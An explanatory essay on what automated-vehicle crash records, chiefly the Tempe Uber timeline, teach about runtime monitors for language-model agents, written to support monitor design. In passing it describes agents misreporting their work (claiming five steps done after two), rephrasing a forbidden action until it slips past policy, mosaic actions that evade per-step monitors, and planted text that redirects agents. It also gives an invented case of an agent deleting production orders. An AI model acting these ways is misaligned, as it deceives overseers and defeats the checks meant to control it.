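# What automated-vehicle crash investigations reveal about runtime monitoring of AI agents

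## Crash investigations, driving software and language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. It can delete files, send messages and spend money, so developers often add a runtime monitor, which watches the system while it operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Automated vehicles have had runtime monitors for years, and some of these monitors have failed publicly. After a serious crash in the United States, federal investigators may obtain the vehicle's logs and publish a timeline of what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, where the software expected it to go and what the brakes did. The most detailed timelines have a resolution of a tenth of a second. They can help people design monitors for agents only if cars and agents fail in similar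 enough ways, and engineers disagree about whether they do.

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. A smoke detector, for example, continuously measures smoke in a kitchen and sounds an alarm when the level passes a fixed threshold. An uncertainty signal is a quantity available during operation that tends to rise when the system is likely to be wrong, such as the size of the pale circle around the dot on a phone's map, which widens when the phone has a poor fix on its position. A fallback is what a system does instead of its planned action after an alarm. In a power cut, many lifts use a battery to move slowly to the nearest floor and open the doors.

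### Who produces the records

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It determines a probable cause and makes nonbinding recommendations, but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, cites the regulation that makes its investigations "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties". Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages. Presumably these rules make companies more willing to hand over data. Uber, whose test vehicle struck the pedestrian, gave investigators a dataset covering the vehicle's entire 39 minutes on public roads, which they used to build their timeline.

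NTSB final reports are among the most trustworthy of these records, but the probable cause is a judgement on the whole accident and may include little about the software. In the Tempe crash, the Board named the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Evidence of what a monitor could have caught is in the factual chapters, which can hold only what the vehicle recorded and what the company told investigators. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford cars running BlueCruise, a system that steers and keeps speed while the driver watches. The cars did not record whether the cruise control that follows posted speed limits was on, or what limit it had detected. The report's explanation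 of why the automatic brakes would probably not respond to a stationary car in such conditions is Ford's own account, given by its representatives in meetings with the Board.

Final reports are also slow. The Tempe report took twenty months and the BlueCruise report about two years. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected a preliminary report within 30 days of that investigation's opening and a final one after 12 to 24 months. The Board publishes less detailed reports in the meantime. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), about a driverless car owned by Alphabet's Waymo, appeared seven weeks after the event with a warning that its contents are "preliminary and subject to change". It gives a sequence of events but no probable cause, so readers can use it to learn what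 happened but should be cautious about inferring why.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. Its defect investigators focus less on single accidents than on whether a whole fleet has a fault that calls for a recall. They begin with a Preliminary Evaluation and may upgrade it to an Engineering Analysis, which involves technical testing and comparison with other manufacturers. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, the agency typically finishes the second stage within 18 months, then either closes the case or presses for a recall.

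The NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, in about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency wrote that the incident data "raise concerns" about the system's ability to detect glare or dust in the air and to warn the driver. It has evidence for this suspicion but has not yet made a finding. The case is based on nine crashes, and the true number may be higher because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly. Tesla estimates that a later software update might have affected three of the nine.

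NHTSA can demand much more information than it publishes. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asked how long the system takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and, for every crash, how much time passed between the last alert and the impact. Designers of monitors would like to see those numbers, but the public probably won't see them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out how much redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the crash reports that companies file with the agency.

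In a recall filing, the manufacturer tells NHTSA what the defect is and how it will fix it. The filing is good evidence that the company shipped a fix but poor evidence that the fix worked. Waymo filed one in December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles that might pass stopped school buses. Eleven months later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after the date on which Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet.

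Studies paid for by the company involved come last. Their writers have access that outsiders lack, but the company chooses the question and decides what to release. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured person in October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's authority to run driverless rides in San Francisco because Cruise had not reported the event fully or promptly. The transport engineer Steven Shladover reports in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that a subsequent internal review exposed serious problems in Cruise's safety culture and its dealings with officials. A conclusion that damages the company that paid for it deserves more credit than one that flatters it, though the company still chose what to examine.

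Five cases, or groups of cases, between them cover every kind of record described above.

| Case | Date | Type of record | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test vehicle, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | NTSB final report | The software tracked a pedestrian for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her correctly, and the operator was looking at her phone |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco | 2 October 2023 | Company's internal review, as described in Scientific American | The vehicle dragged a crash victim trapped beneath it |
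| Ford BlueCruise, San Antonio and Philadelphia | 24 February and 3 March 2024 | NTSB final report | Neither the system nor the driver braked for stationary vehicles |
| Tesla in reduced visibility | Nine crashes; case opened October 2024 | NHTSA defect investigation, still open in July 2026 | The software allegedly did not detect that its cameras had degraded, or alerted the driver too late |
| Waymo and school buses, Austin | 12 January 2026 (one of several incidents) | NTSB preliminary page; recall filing and recall query | A car that had stopped for a school bus drove on after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals |

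### What driving software does

These records describe Uber's 2018 system most fully, dividing its work into stages that begin with detection. The vehicle carried a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. When they picked up an object, the software began to track it and calculate its speed and heading. The software then classified the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", combining data from all three kinds of sensor under a scheme that ranked some kinds of sensor above others and favoured recent observations.

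Prediction came third and depended heavily on how the software had classified an object, so a classification error led to a wrong prediction. The software gave an object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, then combined this goal with the object's past positions to generate possible paths. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the automated vehicle's path.

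The software started with a route that Uber had mapped in advance and revised its plan whenever an object's predicted path crossed the vehicle's. It then controlled the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan, generally making gradual changes rather than sudden ones, with separate rules for emergencies. Other manufacturers divide these stages differently. NHTSA uses one term, object and event detection and response, for everything from detecting an object to reacting to it.

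Every such system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside the mapped area, but the operator was responsible for keeping to the weather limits.

The level of automation determines who must act when something goes wrong. The standards body SAE International calls a system Level 2, or partial automation, when it steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. A Level 4 system does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions and must manage its own failures, if necessary by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop.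 Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. A Level 4 car may still receive remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not drive it. Uber's test vehicle fell between these levels. Its designers meant it to drive the whole route alone, but in an emergency they relied mainly on the person in the driver's seat.

### What an agent does

An agent works in a loop that starts with the model reading its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at one time. The window holds the user's request, any standing instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of tool calls. The model reasons about this text, often in writing, and produces a tool call. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one task.

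*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the loop can go wrong. An overfull context window dilutes the model's attention, and the agent loses track of its task or safety rules. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. The agent also takes its own output as input, which gives it repeated chances to go off course. For example, it may correctly reject a forbidden action, then rephrase much the same action several times until one version gets past the policy. These arguments are based on how the systems work. The paper is short and meant to open a line of research, and it gives no measurements of how often each failure occurs.

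The stages of driving software can be laid over this loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space.

| Stage | Car | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors return an object's position and speed | A list of folders and their sizes arrives in the context |
| Classify | Vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" | The model takes the largest folder for a disposable cache |
| Predict | Where the object will go next | What will stop working if the folder disappears |
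| Plan | A path and speed that avoid the object | Delete the folder, then check the free space |
| Act | Steering, throttle, brakes | A shell command that deletes the folder |

Driving software and language-model agents correspond closely in their inputs and actions, but only loosely in the steps between. Uber's program had a distinct prediction stage, and the vehicle logged its output, so investigators could see that the software predicted the pedestrian would stay still or move along the next lane. An agent may never make a prediction. Bellay and colleagues observe that agents do not naturally consider the consequences of their actions, and propose an extra step, called envisioning, in which the agent works through what would follow if its plan succeeded and if it failed. Without such a step, a monitor can examine only the context, the tool call, and any reasoning the model wrote between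 them.

Detection also differs, which the table doesn't show. A car's sensors scan the road continually, whether or not the software uses the result. An agent mostly gets only the information it requests. If it never checks which programs use the folder, its context will contain no warning. An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions do: Bellay and colleagues imagine a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon. Its later account of those actions can be unreliable too. In another of their examples, an agent completes only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reports all five as done. A speed sensor can be faulty, but it has no such bias toward reporting success. An agent's summary is therefore closer to a driver's statement to the police, and the closest equivalent to a vehicle log is the record its tools keep.

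The levels of driving automation apply more easily to language-model agents. An agent that asks a person to approve each command resembles a Level 2 car, with the same risk that the person stops paying attention. An agent that runs unattended overnight is closer to a Level 4 car and needs a fallback that works without a person.

### The case for learning from cars, and against it

The best-known argument for comparing driving software with large language models is *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 by Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA. Cummings wrote that both use statistics to predict what comes next, whether a word or a steering input, that both give heavy weight to what came just before, and that neither understands its situation. She therefore expected them to fail in similar ways. A car may behave differently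 on the same stretch of road at different hours, possibly because the sun has moved, and a language model may answer differently when someone reorders the words of a prompt. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to the company, its model had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cummings thought language models would do no better in situations that differ from their training data.

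Some of this is out of date. Cummings wrote that the worst a language model does is produce nonsense, whereas a car can kill. That was a fair description of a chatbot, but it does not fit an agent with shell access. She also states flatly that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough, a claim that experiments can test.

The weaker part of the argument is its first premise, that driving software and language models are both statistical. So are weather forecasts, and systems that share this property need not fail alike. Nor do the crash records point mainly to statistical causes. Engineers at Uber wrote a rule that withheld braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. Engineers at Ford set the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. In both cases the stated reason was fear that a false alarm would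 make the car brake when nothing was wrong. Engineers chose these behaviours rather than training a network to produce them. They had to decide how far to trust a fallible component, and anyone who builds a monitor for an agent has to make the same sort of decision, whatever is inside the model.

This is a better argument than the one Cummings made, because it does not depend on cars and language models working alike. Bellay and colleagues reach a similar argument from the study of human error. Safety engineers long ago accepted that pilots and mechanics will make mistakes, and they put much of their effort into the system around the person so that mistakes do less harm. Engineers could take the same approach to agents, even though an agent is nothing like a pilot.

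Shladover disagrees with Cummings. He sees "fundamental differences" between models that arrange words and machines that drive on public roads, mainly because of the standard the machines must meet. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash about once in every 3.6 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once in every 61,000 hours, and complex software rarely runs that long without a failure. He was comparing vehicles with language models in desktop and phone applications, and the difference is smaller for agents whose tools can access a hospital's records or a bank's payments. His argument is relevant to how dependable a monitor must be, but it does not settle whether a design fault found in a car might also appear in an agent.

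The difference in time pressure weakens the comparison more. A car at 45 mph travels 66 feet every second and cannot pause traffic while its software chooses an action. An agent about to delete a folder can usually wait for a second model or a person to review the deletion. If waiting does no harm, much of the evidence about tenths of a second is less relevant to agents. Waiting can sometimes do harm, though, because a payment can time out, and customers may be waiting while an agent repairs a live service.

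Driving systems and language-model agents also differ in their range of possible actions. A driving system controls the car's position across the road and its speed, while a shell will run almost any program. Steps that look harmless one at a time can also add up to something the policy forbids, which Bellay and colleagues call mosaic actions. A monitor that judges each command alone will pass every step. Uber could map every street on which its software would run. Nobody can do the equivalent for an agent with a general-purpose shell, although it is possible for one whose only tool looks up order numbers.

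Hostile input is another difference. Nobody was trying to deceive the software in any of the five cases above, but a web page or email that an agent reads may contain text planted to redirect it. An agent's monitor therefore has to expect deliberate manipulation, on which these crash records offer almost no guidance.

The difference in safe states is the hardest to judge. A car can at least try to stop, though stopping is not always safe. Cummings described stalled robotaxis that blocked junctions and kept out emergency crews, and a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn and was hit by an oncoming Prius. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two partial copies and no working one, but an agent that has only read files can stop at any moment without causing harm. Whether a safe state exists seems to depend on what the agent has already done, much as it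 depends on whether a car has entered the junction.

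## Reading a crash record for what a monitor could have caught: Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 44 mph, in the right-hand lane. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software tracked her from then on, but it did not slow the car for her until 0.2 seconds before impact, if at all.

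The NTSB's timeline is detailed enough for a monitor's designer to work out whether a simple check, using only what the car had recorded by each moment, would have raised an alarm early enough to matter. The timeline first appeared in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page technical account by one investigator, one Uber executive and one Volvo adviser. The final report repeats it with more precise speeds.

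### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 110 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static | 102 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | 82 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | 76 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane | 74 to 52 |
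| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | 50 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | 48 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | 28 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | 22 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | 4 |

We calculated the distances in the last column by multiplying the recorded speeds by the time between rows and adding up the results back from the impact. They are within about 3 m of the two distances the NTSB gives, about 350 feet (107 m) at 5.6 seconds and about 243 feet (74 m) at 3.9 seconds. Rounding in the times could account for most of that difference, since the car covered 2 m every tenth of a second.

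Until 2.5 seconds before the impact, whenever the label changed, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then held for a moment, the software predicted that the object would travel along the lane it was in, like ordinary traffic. Neither prediction put Herzberg in front of the car, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. The software labelled her "other", assumed she would stay still, and planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later it relabelled her as a bicycle. This time it predicted that she would travel along the car's lane, rather than assuming that a newly relabelled object would stay still. The plan to steer round her no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It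 withheld braking for one second under a rule that Uber called action suppression, then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently.

The recorded speeds start to fall about 2.5 seconds before the impact because the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before the impact. A hasty reader could mistake this slowing for a reaction to the pedestrian.

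### Why every prediction was wrong

Uber's software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" because it could not infer their usual direction of travel without identifying them. That was reasonable, but the software also treated these objects as stationary, so an unknown path had the same effect as a confident prediction that the object would not move.

The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, because its designers had not planned for people crossing elsewhere. It could still use such a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and each time it switched between wrong labels, it disregarded where she had been.

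The NTSB's reports don't explain why Uber left these crossings out. The company knew about them. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

IEEE Spectrum's news article *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not label anything a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's factual chapter can be read that way, but the analysis chapter states that the software could identify pedestrians and had no goal of crossing mid-block to assign them. A designer would fix these two faults differently. If the software could never use the label away from a crosswalk, the remedy is to let it. If it could, it failed to recognise this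 particular person, and a better rule about goals would have helped only if the label had also been right.

The *Vehicle Automation Report* contains a similar slip. According to its text, the software first classified Herzberg as "other", but its table shows a "vehicle" label from the radar 0.4 seconds earlier. The table is more reliable because investigators built it directly from the sensor output.

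### How much warning the car needed

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the last moment when acting on it would still prevent the harm. Finding that moment in Tempe requires knowing the car's stopping distance. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, to 5 m/s³.

At 2.6 seconds the car was moving at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s. A stop under these limits has two parts:

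- The braking builds up to full strength over 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.6 m.
- The car then brakes steadily from 15.0 m/s to a standstill, over 15.0² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.1 m.

The total stopping distance is about 42 m. At 2.6 seconds before impact the car had 50 m left, so it could have stopped with about 8 m to spare. At 1.2 seconds, when the software detected the emergency, it had 22 m. The last moment for a full stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at 2.6 seconds would have had a lead time of 0.4 seconds, and the alarm at 1.2 seconds came one second too late.

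That depends heavily on how hard the software may brake. Local police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road. After the crash, Uber also raised its jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The same calculation can be done for each case, using a starting speed of 44.6 mph.

| Braking allowed | Stopping distance (m) | Last moment for a full stop (seconds before impact) |
|---|---|---|
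| Uber's limits at the time (7 m/s², 5 m/s³) | 42 | 2.2 |
| The same braking with the later jerk limit (7 m/s², 20 m/s³) | 32 | 1.7 |
| Everything the tyres could give (0.92 g), applied instantly | 22 | 1.1 |

The bottom row assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, which no brake does. If the brakes had been triggered 1.2 seconds before impact, taken a fifth of a second to respond, and then worked at 0.92 g, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39. If the software had started braking at the same moment under its own limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would still have been building up when it reached her. So the same alarm can be nearly useless or close to sufficient, depending on what it is allowed to trigger. Requiring a full stop is also too strict a test, because a car that only slows down arrives later, and the person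 may have walked clear by then.

### Which simple checks would have fired

At 5.2 seconds, the radar had labelled the object a vehicle and the lidar had labelled it "other". A check that compared the two sensors' labels would have fired then, with 3 seconds of lead time.

Another possible check counts how often the label of a single object changes. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed checks of this kind and cited the NTSB's documents on the Tempe crash as one reason for them. Each check is at most 60 lines of code that examine a model's inputs and outputs and report signs of a possible error, such as an object that rapidly changes class or a car that vanishes from one frame of a video and returns in the next. In tests on television news, driving data, street video and heart recordings, between 88% and 100% of the alarms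 pointed to real errors by the model. The model had been highly confident in some of those errors, so a monitor that tracked only confidence would have missed them.

In the Tempe timeline, the label changed 5.2 seconds before impact and again at 4.2 seconds. The third change came between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, in the row where the label switches "several times". The row begins at 3.8 seconds, which suggests that the third change came then, but the NTSB gives no times within the row, so it is safer to assume the worst case for a monitor, 2.7 seconds. The label changed at least seven times before impact.

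A monitor that fired at the first change would have had 3 seconds of lead time, and one that fired at the second would have had 2. One that fired at the third would have had between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds. Even the shortest of these would have allowed a full stop within Uber's limits if the alarm had triggered braking immediately. If the one-second hold had also applied to this alarm, a third change at 3.8 seconds before impact would still have been early enough, but one at 2.7 seconds would not.

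A monitor might have done better by checking for anything moving sideways towards the car's lane, regardless of its label. But the timeline doesn't include Herzberg's sideways position at each moment, so an outsider can't calculate exactly when that check would have fired.

A later test also suggests that the sensors had picked up enough by then. At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. (Calculating the distance from the car's speeds also gives 88 m at 4.5 seconds.) The result is weak evidence about how the new software would handle other pedestrians, because Uber was testing its own repairs on the crash that had prompted many of them.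 It is much better evidence that the sensor data already contained the necessary information. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the test does not show which change made the difference.

### What the record cannot show

A threshold of three label changes catches this crash, but that is weak evidence for the threshold, because anyone who has read the timeline can pick one that works. A fair test would also count the harmless objects whose labels changed three times, on that trip and on thousands of others. The NTSB published nothing about those objects, so we can't tell how many false alarms the threshold would have caused.

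Other studies suggest that there would have been many alarms. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) built a monitor that hides each object's label, follows the object from one video frame to the next, and compares the labels. When they planted 180 wrong labels in correctly labelled footage, the monitor found all 180 and raised two false alarms. They then ran it on the output of a real detector in five driving scenes from a public dataset. It reported 153 genuine label changes, from 7 to 78 per scene, and 14 that had not happened. The study does not count changes per object, so we can't tell how often a single object would have reached three. Still, a monitor that fired at every change would have sounded repeatedly in ordinary traffic.

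The detector in that study is old, but newer models also change their labels from frame to frame. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that between 16% and 29% of pixels changed label between successive frames of drone footage, depending on the method. The drone's movement explained only part of this. Labeling pixels in aerial footage is very different from detecting pedestrians from a car, so these figures don't show how often a newer car system would relabel a pedestrian.

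*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) suggests when harmless label changes happen. Its roadside lidar system labelled 47 of 48 road users correctly for most of the time they were in view, but the label of one of them passed through several classes while the software was still estimating its size. The system also labelled a test car correctly in 99.6% of frames over 19 passes, and the exceptions came as the car entered the lidar's view. If most harmless changes happen in the first moments after detection, a monitor could ignore changes in those moments and raise fewer false alarms, but in Tempe it would have lost some of the earliest warnings.

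The high accuracy that Kang and colleagues measured doesn't settle this either. They counted an alarm as correct if the model had made an error, whether or not the error endangered anybody. If the software briefly mistook a parked van for a lorry, an alarm would count as correct, even though braking hard in response would be a mistake.

If the check had fired needlessly on one trip in a hundred, it would have caused about 500 unnecessary emergency stops over the fleet's 50,000 trips along this route. Those stops could have led to rear-end collisions. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not report how many followed sudden braking. Outsiders can't work out the real false-alarm rate from the crash record alone, but Uber could have measured it by running the check over its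 stored logs.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the classifier's design, as the probable cause of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The Board attributed this failure to the operator's phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The Board calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

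That estimate required some care, because a camera may capture less than a person would have seen. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested, and a police officer driving the same car there at 5 mph could make out a stand-in from 637 feet away.

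The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the decline in vigilance that sets in when someone supervises a system that usually works. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash, and it had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking without fully replacing it. The Board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

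The Board's findings treat the software's limitations as a risk that Uber should have managed. The system was experimental, and everyone involved expected it to make mistakes. Uber had put a person in the driver's seat to monitor for those mistakes. Showing that a label counter would have fired in time identifies another safeguard that Uber could have had, but it doesn't show that the lack of one caused the crash.

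### Doing the same with an agent's log

Researchers who study failed runs by language-model agents call a similar task failure attribution, which means finding the step that caused the failure. Doing this by hand is slow. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a run may have hundreds of steps, only one of which introduced the fatal error, and that people who trace runs manually are often inconsistent.

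Automated methods are not yet reliable enough to replace human experts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the decisive step in each. The best method that worked from the log alone found that step 30% of the time, even though it was told the correct answer to the task. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving little but the agents' outputs, it found the step only 17% of the time. Rerunning the system from the suspected step, to test what would have changed, raised the figure to 33%. These were older models, and newer ones may do better, but the loss from hiding the inputs, which are comparable to the sensor data in the Tempe timeline, is large enough to take seriously.

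They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake that a later component is supposed to catch, they assign the failure to the point where that component missed it. Under this rule, the decisive failure at Tempe would be the operator's, which matches the NTSB's conclusion. But someone designing a new monitor needs to look earlier, at the period when the mistake was already visible and could still be corrected.

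*DeFA* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to this. A language model reviews the likely errors in a failed run and judges, for each one, whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point and whether taking it would have turned the failure into a success. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two of the rankings incorrectly at step 16, and reports the resulting number at step 19. The method attributes the failure to step 16. This locates the error, but a monitor also needs a visible sign of it early enough for a fallback to work.

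For an agent's log, the method used on the Tempe record comes down to six steps.

1. Find the action that did the harm, and the last moment at which the available fallback could have prevented it.
2. For each step before that, reconstruct what the agent had been given as well as what it wrote.
3. Note what was knowable at that step, ignoring anything that came to light later.
4. Write down the simplest check that would have fired, and work out its lead time.
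5. Run the same check on logs of tasks that went well, and count the alarms.
6. List the causes that lie outside the agent's reasoning.

For the last step, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. In a cognitive error, the agent misreads something or makes a poor decision. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm and the easiest to see in a log, much as the label changes are in the Tempe timeline. System and contextual factors help explain how the agent came to make those errors.

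In an invented example, a company asks an agent to delete last month's test orders from its staging server, a copy of the real system used for testing. The agent connects to db-04, which is actually the production server that handles real customers. As it works, it records its assessment of which server it is using.

| Step | What happens | Server, according to the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent connects to db-04 | Staging |
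| 5 | It opens a settings file containing live payment keys | Production |
| 7 | It finds a folder named "staging_old" | Staging |
| 10 | It sees an order that arrived a minute ago | Production |
| 12 | It rereads the request, which mentions staging | Staging |
| 13 | It deletes 40,000 orders | Staging |

The deletion at step 13 does the harm, and the company has no backup, so a monitor has to act before that command runs. It was possible to tell from step 5 that db-04 was not a staging server, since a staging server should not hold live payment keys. A check that counts changes in the agent's notes, with a threshold of three, fires at step 10. The fallback is to block deletions until the agent has looked up db-04 in the company's list of servers, which takes one step. The check leaves enough time for the lookup, and would have done so even if it had fired at step 12, because the deletion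 can wait, whereas the car in Tempe kept moving while its software computed a response.

The company then runs the check on 300 tasks that went well, and it fires in 45 of them. In 40 of those, the agent had moved from one server to another, usually to copy files, so the change in its notes was correct. The engineers then make the check restart its count whenever the agent opens a new connection. It now fires in 5 of the 300 tasks, and it still fires at step 10 of the failed task, where the agent connected only once.

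Finally, they look for causes outside the agent's reasoning and find that the staging server password it was given also worked on production.

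## Choosing uncertainty signals for a language-model agent

In the staging-server example, the monitor could count changes in the agent's notes only because the agent happened to write down which server it was using. A developer can compute several other uncertainty signals, most of which work without such notes.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it requires | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read how likely the model considered each word or word fragment it wrote | Probabilities that closed models often do not provide | Almost none |
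| Stated confidence | Ask the model for its chance of success | Text output | One line per step, or a separate review |
| Disagreement among samples | Generate the answer or action several times and compare | Text output | One more generation per sample |
| Activation readings | Train a small classifier on the model's internal state | The model's weights, and past runs with known outcomes | Almost none after training |
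| Changes of plan or belief | Count reversals in what the agent writes | Written notes or reasoning | Almost none |
| Repeated tool errors | Count failed or duplicate calls | The tool log | Almost none |

According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and it is needed more when an action has higher stakes or is harder to undo. A developer could therefore compute the signals that take little compute at every step and save repeated sampling for deletions, payments and messages.

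### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a signal separates failures from successes. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

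Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence in each of 100 tasks, it should succeed at about 80 of them. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

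Suppose two agents each succeed at 60 of 100 tasks. The first states 60% confidence every time, so its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because the number never varies. The second states 95% on the tasks it solves and 85% on those it fails, so its AUROC is 1 and its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. An alarm that triggers below 90% would catch every failure by the second agent, but no threshold can separate the first agent's failures from its successes.

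An uncertainty signal can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between successful and failed runs, or the reverse. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) predicted an agent's success on 300 multi-step questions from only the number of steps it had taken. The calibration error was just 0.046, but the AUROC was 0.56. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the confidence that agents stated after finishing long web-research tasks had a calibration error of 0.34 but an AUROC of 0.85. A developer can correct poor calibration by adjusting each confidence level to match how often the agent succeeded at that level in past runs. This cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of the runs unchanged.

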